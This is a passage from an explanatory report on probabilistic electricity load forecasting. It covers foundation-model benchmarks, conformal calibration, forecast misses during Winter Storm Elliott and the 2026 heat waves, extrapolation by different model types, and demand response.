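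Bad weather forecasts can be worse than none if a model relies on them too heavily. When Kaljevic and colleagues gave Chronos-2 noisy values of the next day's temperatures and generation mix in California, its error was 2.60%, slightly higher than the 2.55% without them. At that noise level, the neural network TimesNet was more accurate than Chronos-2 on all three grids they tested. Repeating the feeder test with archived four-day weather forecasts would show whether Chronos-2 keeps its lead there.

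### A second benchmark on the same feeders

Foundation models do not always beat models trained on local data. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), also from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used the same 200 feeders in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*. They forecast hourly loads over four days, making a new forecast every hour. They also included the total load of the region's transmission grid and the loads of 287 electricity customers in Portugal.

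A standard Transformer had a lower average error than Chronos-2. It was significantly better on 46% of the feeders and significantly worse on 20%. Chronos-2 was the most accurate model for the first six hours, but its error grew faster after that.

The two studies' results probably differ because Hertel and colleagues used stronger trained models. They tried 100 configurations of each and retrained the models every month. Kaas and colleagues trained theirs once, and they say that more sophisticated conventional models could narrow the gap. An operator with little time or data may still prefer Chronos-2, which needs no training.

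On the regional grid, Chronos-2 made large errors around holidays. It predicted too much load just before Christmas, when many people were already off work, and too little in January, when normal load returned. The January error could matter for peaks, because people return to work in the middle of winter. Adding inputs for school holidays and long weekends helped, but trained neural networks remained more accurate.

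Chronos-2 had the lowest average error on the Portuguese customers, but it had been pretrained on their earlier loads. Hertel and colleagues tested only central forecasts and did not report errors at peaks, so it is unclear from their study whether the Transformer would also give better upper quantiles.

### Recalibrating intervals with past errors

If a model's intervals are too narrow, a forecaster can widen them with conformal prediction, which uses errors on past occasions outside the training data. For a 90% interval, a common version works as follows:

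1. For each past occasion, calculate how far the actual load y was outside the interval: s = max(lower limit − y, y − upper limit). This score is negative if the load was inside.
2. Sort the m scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both limits outward by that amount, or inward if it is negative.

With 199 past occasions, the forecaster takes the 180th smallest score. If it is 3 kW, each limit moves out by 3 kW. The new interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the next load if the past and future occasions are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probabilities. This holds however poor the original model is.

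Load data do not meet this condition, but the method can still work well on average. In *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) put 90% intervals around the New York grid operator's day-ahead forecasts for 2014 to 2026. The intervals contained 89.5% of 111,010 hourly loads and were about 1,000 MW wide on average. With the simpler of two methods, yearly coverage ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. Zhai and colleagues did not report coverage at peak hours.

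How often a forecast interval contains the actual load depends on which past errors are used to build it. For hourly demand in the Australian state of Victoria, *pyconformal* (2026) reports that one forecasting package's default 90% intervals, which used errors from just two past periods, covered only 64.7% of loads. Recalibrating before every forecast with all the errors known by then raised coverage to the stated 90%.

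A forecast interval can have the correct coverage on average but fall far short on hot days. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 GW on 90% of days and 3 GW on the 10% that the forecaster expects to be hot. If the interval has the same width every day, it must extend about 1.9 GW either side of the forecast to cover 90% of loads overall. It then covers 95% of loads on ordinary days but only 48% on hot ones. Calibrating the two groups separately would give 90% coverage on both, with intervals extending 1.6 GW either side of the forecast on ordinary days and 4.9 GW on hot ones.

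*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) reports this problem in British electricity prices, which spike much more sharply than load. A neural network's 90% intervals covered 89.5% of hourly prices in 2025 but only 12% of the 52 prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. Recalibrating the intervals with recent errors raised these figures to 90.0% and 19%. Combining the network with two other models, including a forest of decision trees that retains past spikes, raised coverage of the high prices to 65% with almost no change in the intervals' average width.

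These figures are for hours chosen by their actual price, so 90% was not a realistic target for the spikes. But over all hours, with no selection by price, the combination also had a lower pinball loss for the 95% quantile, 1.15 compared with 1.39 for the network. This supports the conclusion that better information about when spikes will come helps more than moving every limit by the same amount.

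Forecasters can also make the correction depend on conditions known in advance. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives more weight to past errors from similar conditions. For renewable generation, this widened the intervals in some hours, narrowed them around midday and kept coverage near its target throughout the day, whereas the standard method widened the intervals equally at every hour.

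Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, forecast the load of a cluster of 448 AI chips. The cluster had become busier partway through the training period, and a boosted-tree model's day-ahead 90% intervals covered only 63.4% of later loads. They grouped the errors by how busy and how variable the cluster was at the time of the forecast, then corrected each quantile using errors from similar conditions in the previous two weeks. This raised coverage to 87.3% overall, and from 57.3% to 82.2% in the worst-covered group. The correction did little for a neural network that already covered 87.6%, and it made that model's intervals 16% wider.

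The same approach could calibrate load forecasts separately for days expected to be hot, but there are few such days. A 95% upper limit needs at least 19 past errors, and with exactly 19 the correction is the largest of them. On the invented grid, the forecast reaches 120 GW on 6.4 days a year, so collecting 19 errors would take about three years. A correction larger than any past error requires an assumption about the tail of the error distribution, such as that it follows an extreme value distribution.

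Even a well-calibrated quantile for each quarter-hour does not give the risk for a whole evening. Load would stay below its 95% quantile throughout a four-hour peak 44% of the time if errors were independent between quarter-hours, and 95% of the time if they were identical. Real errors fall between these cases, so an operator setting a single reserve for the whole period needs to know how strongly errors are correlated across quarter-hours.

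Yao and colleagues tested this by simulating 200 possible days for each forecast and setting the reserve from the largest error in each simulated day, aiming for a shortfall on 10% of occasions. Drawing each hour's load independently made the simulated loads fluctuate too much from hour to hour, resulting in a reserve of 9.43 kW and a shortfall rate of 3.3%. When they reordered the same hourly values to follow the pattern of past errors, the reserve fell to 7.59 kW and the shortfall rate rose to 7.6%. The combined cost of reserves and shortfalls fell by 10.6%.

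## Winter Storm Elliott: load outside the training data

A forecaster can recalibrate a model only with errors from days like the one ahead, and sometimes the record contains no such days. Winter Storm Elliott brought severe cold to much of the central and eastern United States from 22 to 24 December 2022. Grid operators knew it was coming, because the National Weather Service had warned on 14 December of a high risk of temperatures much below normal, but their load forecasts were still far too low.

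*Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards (NERC), reviewed 64 forecasts of peak load that eight grid operators made for 23 and 24 December, one to four days ahead. Only eight of the forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, although many of these operators aim for about 3% or less.

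### Forecast and actual peaks

The table covers PJM, ERCOT (the operator for most of Texas) and MISO (the operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South). The MISO figures and ERCOT's forecasts for 22 and 23 December come from S&P Global (2023). The other figures come from ERCOT (2023) and PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023).

| Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Shortfall as share of actual |
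|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0% |
| ERCOT, 23 December | about 71,000 | 73,910 | about 4% |
| ERCOT, 24 December | 64,614 | 65,570 | 1.5% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6% |
| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% |

S&P Global gives a higher PJM peak for 23 December, roughly 140,500 MW, and puts it 8% above a forecast of 127,000 MW, but the difference between those two figures is almost 11%. PJM's own figures include the load that customers cut at its request, so they are closer to what people would otherwise have used.

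The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the central plains, told S&P Global that its peak forecasts for the storm were off by 9%. Its load reached 47,157 MW on 22 December. If the 9% applies to that peak, the forecast was about 42,900 MW, below SPP's previous winter record of 43,661 MW. New England's peak forecast was close to the actual load.

Forecasts made further ahead could be much worse. On 20 December, ERCOT expected 47,961 MW on Christmas morning, 21% below the actual load of 60,870 MW. By 24 December it had raised the forecast to 58,262 MW, which was still 4% too low.

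Regression to the mean explains only part of these errors. PJM's peak on 23 December was about 25,000 MW above that of an average winter day. If its forecasts explained 90% of the variance in winter peaks, the expected shortfall on a day with that load would be a tenth of 25,000, or 2,500 MW. The actual shortfall was 9,042 MW. One day's error could be chance, but most of the 64 forecasts erred in the same direction, and the operators had been expecting extreme cold. The forecasts were not independent, since they all concerned the same storm, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts for 64 separate cold days would be.

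Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for state and federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Like the yearly average in the earlier example, a monthly average would hardly show the problem, because PJM's peak error exceeded 3% on only one day between 1 and 23 December, which must have been the 23rd.

Power plant failures were a greater danger to the grid than the low forecasts. PJM had about 158,000 MW of capacity ready for 23 December, enough to cover the forecast error, but by the next morning about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. Operators in the Southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of load in total. FERC and NERC concluded that accurate load forecasts alone could not have made up for so many failed power plants.

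### Which models the operators used

PJM used neural networks. Anastasio (2020), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting*, lists eight PJM models:

- Four neural networks, one based on temperature, one on an index of how the weather feels, and two designed for sudden changes in the weather.
- Two programs that look for similar days in the past.
- Two blends that give the most weight to the models that have been performing best.

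PJM described the same eight models in October 2023, so it was almost certainly using them during the storm. PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* identifies the basic model for average days as a neural network. Three vendors supplied the models with hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations. Dispatchers could choose among the models and change the result, so the errors may not have come from the neural networks alone.

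The other operators' descriptions are less specific. ERCOT used models it had developed with Itron software and kept vendors' models as a backup. SPP combined systems from General Electric and Enverus with its own. MISO described the industry's usual models only as "heavily dependent on historical data". These descriptions don't establish that the operators used neural networks, so the storm is better evidence about forecasting from past load in general than about neural networks in particular.

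### Why the forecasts were too low

PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which contained no cold as severe as that of 23 December. Loads that high had occurred before, however. Sotkiewicz (2023) lists PJM's ten highest winter peaks before the storm, which ranged from 136,419 to 143,434 MW. The latest was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the training data began. FERC and NERC found that most of the operators they examined relied on about three years of past load. For one of these operators, the cold was three standard deviations below its normal December lows.

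MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those expected on 23 December. SPP had too little data on extreme wind chill. ERCOT had records from a colder storm, Uri, in February 2021, but had cut power to millions of customers during that storm. Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, told ERCOT's board that it had no load data for such temperatures that was unaffected by these cuts. Recorded load during Uri peaked at 69,812 MW, but ERCOT estimates that it would have reached 76,819 MW without the cuts. A model trained on the recorded values would underestimate load in severe cold.

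The storm also combined conditions that rarely occur together. In parts of PJM's region, the temperature fell by 29 °F in 12 hours, exceeding the previous record of 22 °F from 2014. Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016, so PJM's training data had no example of that either. Load is usually lower during holidays because many businesses close. PJM had tended to forecast too much load at this time of year, and the changes it made to correct this probably lowered its forecasts for the storm.

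In the severe cold, load did not drop for the holiday as it usually does. The lowest load on 24 December was higher than the highest load on that date in the previous ten years. Closed offices use less power for lights and computers but still need some heat, and people at home heat their houses all day. A model that learns the effect of holidays from mild Decembers will subtract too much load from its forecast in a freeze.

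Errors in the weather forecasts added to the shortfall, especially in Texas, where the cold front reached major cities several hours early and temperatures fell further than forecast. If a front that lowers the temperature by 29 °F over 12 hours arrives four hours early, temperatures during the drop are almost 10 °F below the forecast. PJM measured a load increase of roughly 900 MW per degree of cooling in cold weather, so an error of that size would add about 8,700 MW to load across its whole region.

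A timing error matters most while the front is passing, but PJM's forecast was just as poor on 24 December, after the cold had arrived. Some operators reran their models with the actual temperatures, a check known as a backcast. FERC and NERC report that the backcasts were still wrong, so inaccurate temperature forecasts were only part of the cause.

Electric heating is another likely reason. A heat pump moves heat from outdoors into a building, which takes less electricity than producing the same heat with a resistance heater. It becomes less efficient as the air outside gets colder, and eventually it can't supply enough heat, so a backup resistance heater switches on. A house that needs 0.2 kW of heat for every degree below 65 °F needs 6.6 kW at 32 °F. A heat pump that delivers 2.5 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity draws 2.6 kW to supply that. At −10 °F the house needs 15 kW of heat.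 If the pump supplies 9 kW, now delivering only 2 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity, and the backup heater supplies the other 6 kW, the house draws 10.5 kW of electricity.

The need for heat has slightly more than doubled, but electricity use has quadrupled. This matches FERC and NERC's description of homes with heat pumps, which use up to four times as much electricity at −10 °F as at 32 °F. Wind further increases the need for heat by forcing cold air into buildings. A rapid drop in temperature also makes heaters run continuously, so more of them draw power at once than in ordinary cold weather, when they switch on and off at different times.

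A software upgrade that went live on 6 December also contributed to ERCOT's error by making its models subtract the holiday effect twice. If a holiday normally lowers load by 4%, subtracting the effect twice lowers the forecast by 7.8%. If cold weather cancels the usual reduction, the forecast is then 7.8% too low. ERCOT noticed that its forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low and switched to the vendors' models, whose forecasts were also too low, but by less.

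Itron disputes part of this account. Frank Monforte, its director of forecasting solutions, told S&P Global that the software was not at fault and that ERCOT had lacked time to test the upgrade thoroughly. Double counting probably doesn't explain ERCOT's largest error, the 8.0% shortfall on 22 December, because ERCOT links the double counting to 23 and 24 December. The early arrival of the front is a more likely cause. During the storm, large customers responded to high prices by cutting their use by up to about 1,400 MW. Without those cuts, the shortfall might have been larger.

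### Why New England's peak forecast held

Matt Kakley, a spokesperson for ISO New England, told S&P Global he couldn't point to a specific reason for the grid operator's accurate forecast, but he offered two possible explanations. New England homes depend less on electricity for heating, so severe cold raises load less there. Temperatures may also have been closer to normal than in other regions, which would have given the forecasting software more comparable days.

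New England still had trouble outside the peak hours. The Arctic air moved further east than expected, and temperatures fell below the forecast. This weather error came without a large error in the peak load forecast, as we would expect if load there responds less to cold. But this is one region in one storm, and the weather error may have come at a time of day when it did less harm.

### How different models extrapolate

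Extrapolation means predicting for conditions outside the range of the training data, and different types of model do it differently. Suppose a grid's load is 60 GW at 60 °F and rises by 1 GW for each degree the temperature falls. The coldest day in the training data was 20 °F, when load reached 100 GW. Below 20 °F, backup heaters switch on and load rises by 1.5 GW per degree, but this change doesn't appear in the training data.

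| | 20 °F | 5 °F | −10 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual load | 100 GW | 122.5 GW | 145 GW |
| Decision trees | 99 GW | 99 GW | 99 GW |
| Saturating neural network | 100 GW | 110.5 GW | 116.7 GW |
| Linear model or ReLU network | 100 GW | 115 GW | 130 GW |

A decision tree predicts the average load of a group of similar past days. Here the coldest group covers 20 to 22 °F and has an average load of 99 GW, so the tree forecasts 99 GW for every colder day. A random forest can never predict more than the highest load in its training data. Boosted trees can go a little higher when several inputs are extreme at once, such as cold and wind, but the effect of temperature stops growing below the coldest split. A program that copies the load from a similar past day has much the same limit.

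Some neural networks use S-shaped functions that level off, or saturate, for large inputs. The network in the table has one such function and predicts

load = 80 + 43.3 × tanh((40 − T) / 40)

where T is the temperature in °F. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the forecast can never exceed 123.3 GW. Yet between 20 and 60 °F this curve stays within 0.7 GW of the true straight line. A test on ordinary winter days would hardly distinguish it from a linear model, although their forecasts are 13 GW apart at −10 °F.

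Many newer networks use a function called ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. A simple network of these functions produces a chain of straight segments, and the last one continues indefinitely. In the table, that last segment has the right slope for the training data but misses the effect of the backup heaters, so the forecast is 7.5 GW too low at 5 °F and 15 GW too low at −10 °F.

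The last segment can also have the wrong slope if it is fitted to only a few days. Suppose it is fitted to two, one at 22 °F and one at 20 °F. If load happens to be 1 GW lower than usual on the first day and 1 GW higher on the second, the slope doubles and the forecast for 5 °F is 131 GW, which is 8.5 GW too high. If load is instead 1 GW higher on the first day and 1 GW lower on the second, the segment is flat and the forecast is 99 GW, no better than the trees' forecast.

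The real curve also doesn't have to keep getting steeper. Once every heater is running continuously, load can't rise much further, and homes get colder instead. A model that extends a steep slope into even colder weather could then overestimate load. The safest assumption about the curve's shape depends on how people heat their homes, which may not be clear from past load alone.

A tree model that predicts the change in load from the previous day can forecast more than 100 GW, because it adds that change to the latest load. But it can't predict a larger change than any in its training data, so it would work better on the second day of a long freeze than during a record temperature drop like that of 23 December.

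### Tests with unseen weather

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly in weather forecasting by removing extreme events from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of FourCastNet, a neural-network weather model, on all the global weather data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the three strongest categories. They then tested both versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

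The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. Its training data included many weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them. Since the two versions differed only in their training data, regression to the mean can't explain the gap between them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained versions of the network on data that left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. Apparently the network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one basin to another.

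Record-breaking heat, cold and wind provide a broader but less controlled test. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the physics-based model HRES. HRES had smaller errors on records at nearly all forecast horizons. The AI models predicted temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

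Part of that pattern would appear even if the AI models extrapolated perfectly, because Zhang, Fischer and colleagues selected occasions when a record was broken. The newer comparison by Biegert and colleagues showed that selecting cases this way can favor HRES over an AI model that does better when false alarms are also counted. The cyclone experiment is therefore the stronger evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

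A load forecaster who uses an AI weather model could face two errors that both lower the load forecast. On the invented grid, if the weather model predicts 8 °F and the actual temperature is 5 °F, the linear load model forecasts 112 GW when actual load is 122.5 GW. The temperature forecast accounts for 3 GW of the 10.5 GW shortfall, and the load model's extrapolation accounts for the other 7.5 GW.

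### Errors in temperature inputs

Temperature errors can also make a load model respond too weakly to cold in the first place. If random errors in the recorded temperature are independent of the true temperature, the slope that a linear model learns is

true slope × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(u))

where T is the true temperature and u is the error. The errors spread the recorded temperatures out without changing the loads, so the same range of load stretches over a wider range of temperature. This is called regression dilution. It could arise if a few weather stations stand in for the temperatures at millions of homes, since a station can be warmer or colder than the surrounding towns.

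When the standard deviation is 10 °F for winter temperatures and 4 °F for the errors, the model learns 86% of the true slope. If load rises by 1 GW for each degree the temperature drops, it is 30 GW higher on a day 30 °F colder than average, but the model predicts an increase of only 25.9 GW.

The flatter slope gives the right average load as long as the temperature errors stay the same size. When a station records a temperature 30 °F below average, part of that difference is probably error, and the true temperature is on average only 25.9 °F below. The flattening becomes a problem when the model receives more accurate temperature data than it had in training. For example, a company might train the model on old forecasts made five days ahead and then use it with day-ahead forecasts. The model would then respond too little to cold that the new forecasts predict quite accurately.

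The error in a good weather forecast is different because the forecast is close to the conditional mean of the temperature, so a linear model trained on such forecasts learns the right slope. But if the relationship between load and temperature is nonlinear, a model trained on actual temperatures can still underestimate load when it is given a single forecast temperature.

On the invented grid, the curve gets steeper below 20 °F. Suppose the forecast is 20 °F and the actual temperature varies around it with a standard deviation of 5 °F. Even a load model with the true curve would predict 100 GW. But load rises by 1.5 GW for each degree below 20 °F and falls by only 1 GW for each degree above it, so the average load is 101 GW. Running the model with a range of possible temperatures and averaging the results would remove this 1 GW error. Averaging would not help if every temperature in the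 range were too warm or if the model lacked the steeper part of the curve.

### Finding data for cold outside the record

An operator can most easily find extreme days in its own archive. Nine of the ten winter peaks that Sotkiewicz lists came between January 2014 and January 2019, so PJM would have included them by starting its training data in 2014. All ten were in January or February, however, so a model would have learned little from them about severe cold during the Christmas holidays. Older data also come from a time with fewer solar panels and different heating systems. Removing the trend before training, as the swissknife team did in the BigDEAL Challenge, can adjust for slow changes in load but not for a change in how strongly load responds to cold.

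Data from power cuts need more care because recorded load understates demand. ERCOT could treat the loads recorded during Uri as lower limits, using the censored regression described earlier for chillers. It could also train on its estimate of what load would have been without the cuts. But that estimate comes from a model, and any extrapolation error in that model would carry over to the new one.

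Forecasters could also train models on data from regions that have already had such weather. The cyclone experiment is somewhat encouraging because the network could use patterns from one ocean to make predictions in another. Load patterns are harder to transfer because the relation between temperature and load depends on local buildings and heating. Data from a 5 °F day in a region that heats mostly with gas would not show the effect of electric backup heaters. A model trained on several regions would need data on how many homes in each use heat pumps or resistance heating, and ideally on how well insulated they are.

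Simulation can supply training data for days that no region has recorded. A physical model of homes and heating systems can estimate load at 5 °F and −10 °F. With those estimates in the training data, even decision trees could predict 122.5 GW at 5 °F on the invented grid. But if the simulation leaves out the backup heaters, it will produce 115 GW, and the trees will learn that instead. The simulation should therefore reproduce smart-meter readings from the coldest weather on record before anyone relies on it.

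A forecaster can also build extrapolation into the model, for example by fitting a straight line to load and temperature and using decision trees to correct its errors. A neural network can correct a physical model of cooling load in a similar way. On the invented grid, the line would have no error near 20 °F for the trees to correct, so the forecast at 5 °F would follow the line to 115 GW instead of stopping at 99 GW. Replacing the line with a physical model that includes backup heating could close the remaining gap. However, the evidence for such hybrids in cooling comes more from ordinary conditions than from unprecedented weather.

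The storm provides some indirect evidence that understanding heating load improves forecasts. FERC and NERC found that operators that better understood what drives their load in extreme cold made better short-term forecasts. The comparison was not controlled, and those operators may also have had easier weather or more staff. On 24 December, the two operators that added a margin for forecast error had the lowest average errors, which could reflect the margin more than any better model. FERC and NERC also describe combining smart-meter data with AI as a promising way to find out how much of an area's load comes from heating.

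PJM has since worked on other types of model, including boosted trees and several kinds of neural network, along with a step to correct bias (PJM, 2024). Neither boosted trees nor a correction based on past errors can by itself extrapolate load to weather colder than the training data. ISO New England responded to concerns about its winter forecasts partly by adding more cities to its weather inputs. That could reduce errors in the estimated temperature but would not add data on how load behaves in unfamiliar cold.

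SPP's staff sort by size their past errors in forecasting load, wind power and generator failures, and look for the weather conditions that accompany each group. They then estimate the range of possible errors for every hour of the next seven days, including the chance that several errors happen together. During Elliott, these estimates led SPP to start some slow-starting power stations early.

Operators can compare these remedies without waiting for another storm. They could copy the cyclone experiment by removing the coldest days from the training data, training each type of model on the rest, and testing it on the days they removed. PJM could also take a model trained on data since mid-2019 and test it on the cold days of 2014 and 2015, adjusting for changes in load over the years. Using the temperatures recorded on those days would keep weather forecast errors out of the comparison. Selecting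 the test days by temperature, not by load, would avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

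## The heat waves of summer 2026: how grid operators adjust for peaks

In early July 2026, PJM again faced weather outside its records, but its forecasts were much more accurate than during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. On 2 July, the region's load-weighted average temperature reached a record 97 °F, according to Dajewski's *June Hot Weather Operations* (2026), a review by PJM's dispatch manager. A day in July 2012 had reached 96 °F, so the models didn't have to extrapolate as far as they did during Elliott.

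That morning, PJM expected load to break its record of 165,563 MW from August 2006, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*. Metered load peaked below that, at 162,713 MW at 5:55 p.m., but PJM had called on demand response, which pays customers to cut their load when the grid is under strain. Adding the estimated cuts back gives a peak of 168,158 MW, 2,595 MW above the old record. In August, PJM still described this figure as preliminary.

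### Forecasts and actual peaks

In the table, a positive error means that the forecast was too high. PJM's actual peak for 2 July includes the estimated demand response.

| Grid and day | Forecast issued | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 29 June | 26 June, 5 a.m. | 141,807 | 144,200 | −1.7% |
| PJM, 30 June | 26 June, 5 a.m. | 150,188 | 149,700 | +0.3% |
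| PJM, 1 July | 26 June, 5 a.m. | 157,827 | 161,600 | −2.3% |
| PJM, 2 July | 26 June, 5 a.m. | 160,892 | 168,158 | −4.3% |
| PJM, 2 July | Close of day-ahead bidding | 166,074 | 168,158 | −1.2% |
| PJM, 2 July | Reported on 2 July | 166,241 | 168,158 | −1.1% |
| New York, 2 July | 1 July | 32,410 | about 31,000 | about +5% |
| New York, 2 July | Reported on 2 July | 32,197 | about 31,000 | about +4% |
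| PJM, 2 September | Not stated | Not stated | 141,533 | Too high |

The American Public Power Association (2026) published the forecasts of 26 June. The later PJM forecasts come from *Queue the Fireworks* (Torres, 2026) and S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand* (2026). The first New York forecast is from NYISO, and the second is also from S&P Global.

PJM's forecast for 2 July was more than 7,000 MW too low six days ahead and about 2,100 MW too low by the close of day-ahead bidding. Those shortfalls are relative to what customers would have used if PJM had not asked some of them to stop. Compared with metered load, which reflects those requests, the same day-ahead forecast was 2.1% too high. Whether the forecast was too low or too high therefore depends on which of the two loads it was meant to predict.

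New York's peak of about 31 GW was well below both its forecast and its 2013 record of 33,956 MW. *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) takes the peak figure from preliminary federal data. If that figure is rounded to the nearest gigawatt, the 1 July forecast could have been off by anywhere from 3 to 6%.

PJM's peak load fell from 152,518 MW on September 1 to 141,533 MW on September 2. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (2026) says the second peak was lower than forecast because of storms, but doesn't give the initial forecast. That forecast may already have included part of the drop of about 11,000 MW, so the drop doesn't measure the forecast error.

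### Why a forecast of a record can prove too high

A late-afternoon thunderstorm can cool a city just as load approaches its peak. Smoker and Kimmel report that PJM's peak forecast for 4 July was 4.6% too high because the western part of its region was cooler and rainier than expected. Storms can also change when the peak occurs. On 21 July, they made it come earlier, but load was still higher than PJM had expected because the weather was warmer than forecast.

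Thick wildfire smoke had a similar effect in a second heat wave in mid-July, when it helped keep temperatures 2 to 7 °F below the day-ahead forecast, according to Dajewski's *July Hot Weather Operations* (2026). Load peaked at 159,021 MW on 15 July, and the forecast from 6 p.m. the day before was roughly 5,500 MW (3.5%) too high. PJM has measured a load increase of 2,600 MW per degree on hot days, so a temperature error of just over two degrees would be enough to explain the difference.

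PJM also said that the holiday and "possible saturation" made load difficult to model during the early July heat wave. If most air conditioners are running continuously, load stops rising with temperature, and a model can forecast too much. The same can happen with heaters in extreme cold.

Publishing a high forecast can help make it wrong, because customers may respond by using less power. NYISO published its forecast of 32,410 MW and suggested that people raise their thermostats and postpone using large appliances. The governor made a similar appeal on 2 July, and Con Edison, the utility that serves New York City, asked customers to limit their use of air conditioners between 2 and 10 p.m. These appeals may explain part of the gap between forecast and actual load in New York, but meter readings cannot isolate their effect, because some households would have turned down their air conditioning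 anyway and others ignored the request.

PJM also came close to relying on public appeals. At 5:36 p.m. on 2 July, it told grid companies serving Baltimore, Washington and much of Virginia to consider asking the public to save power, according to its operations log (PJM, 2026).

### How demand response lowers recorded peaks

*Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of demand response at PJM. Emergency demand response comes from customers whose own generators are permitted to run only after PJM declares a certain level of emergency. Pre-emergency demand response comes from the other customers who have committed to cut load when PJM asks. Under economic demand response, customers offer to cut load when the price makes it worthwhile.

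On 2 July, PJM sent the first pre-emergency notice at 11:30 a.m., and customers began cutting their use at 1:30 p.m. PJM called on emergency demand response at 5 p.m., after some generators tripped offline, and released the last customers at 9:30 p.m. The cuts therefore lowered recorded load for eight hours, not just at the peak.

To recover what load would have been, an operator adds the cuts back:

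unrestricted load = metered load + estimated reduction

The reduction in demand is hard to measure. A meter can show that a factory used 6 MW, but not that it would have used 10 MW if the grid operator hadn't asked it to cut back. The operator has to estimate the 10 MW, usually from the factory's load at other times. If those were cooler days and the factory would really have used 11 MW, the estimated reduction is 1 MW too small, and adding it back to the metered load gives a peak that is too low. The correction can therefore underestimate peak demand, just as a load forecast can.

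PJM's preliminary figure relies on expected reductions rather than such a comparison. The companies managing the customers had said they expected to deliver about 6,113 MW of cuts on 2 July, averaged over the hours from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. If PJM added this full amount to metered load, metered load averaged 162,045 MW in the peak hour. Load without demand response would then have set a record if customers actually cut at least 3,518 MW, or 58% of the expected amount. A record is therefore likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

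Micek reports that confirming the cuts takes about 60 days because PJM has to collect meter data. Those data were due on 31 August for payments and on 14 September for checks on whether customers had met their commitments.

Leaving out demand response can greatly distort a model. PJM's average temperature was 95 °F on 1 July and 97 °F on 2 July. With demand response added back, the peak rose by about 6,600 MW between the two days, or 3,300 MW per degree. The metered peak rose by only about 400 MW, or 200 MW per degree. A model trained on metered load could wrongly show air-conditioning demand levelling off at 95 °F, because PJM had asked customers to cut back. Two days of temperatures rounded to whole degrees are too little data to measure how much load rises per degree, but they show why a test for saturation should use load with demand response added back.

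Demand response lowers metered load below what customers would otherwise have used, so a model trained on that load can underestimate peak demand. A chiller at full capacity causes the same problem, because its metered power stops rising even if the need for cooling keeps growing. Demand response is easier to correct for because the operator knows when it asked for cuts and roughly how much it expected. The operator can add those estimated cuts back to the metered load before training the model, then subtract any cuts it plans to call from the forecast. It has no such record of voluntary savings after a public appeal.

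The problem also affects less extreme days. PJM used demand response again on 1 September and during the hot spell of 15 to 18 September, when load peaked at just under 127,000 MW, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026). By 18 September, 20.7% of the system's capacity was out of service, much of it for planned maintenance. A modeler who added curtailed load back to the data only for days near the annual peak would miss these reductions.

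### Raising the forecast by hand

Operators can adjust a model's forecast. The market report that Dias Garcia and colleagues quote describes California's upward adjustments as routine, but the description doesn't give their size or cost. ISO New England's July adjustment, described earlier, added 650 MW. It replaced a forecast that proved 1.7% too high with one that was 4.8% too high.

A rough calculation shows why an operator might still make that adjustment. Suppose keeping an extra 650 MW ready for four hours costs $50 per megawatt-hour (an invented figure), or $130,000 in total. Cutting off 650 MW of load for one hour would cost customers about $22.8 million, using Brattle's estimate of $35,000 per megawatt-hour for Texas. The adjustment therefore pays for itself if it prevents one such outage every 175 times the operator makes it. On a day when every generator is already running, however,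 changing the forecast cannot add another 650 MW of supply.

Such a margin should depend on the costs of each kind of error, as the choice of a quantile does. It should also be applied only once. If the model already forecasts a high quantile and a dispatcher adds 3% for safety, the forecast allows for the same risk twice. Manual changes also make published forecasts a poor guide to the model's accuracy, since a good result on a hot day may be due to the dispatcher's adjustment.

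### Reserves and the one-in-ten load

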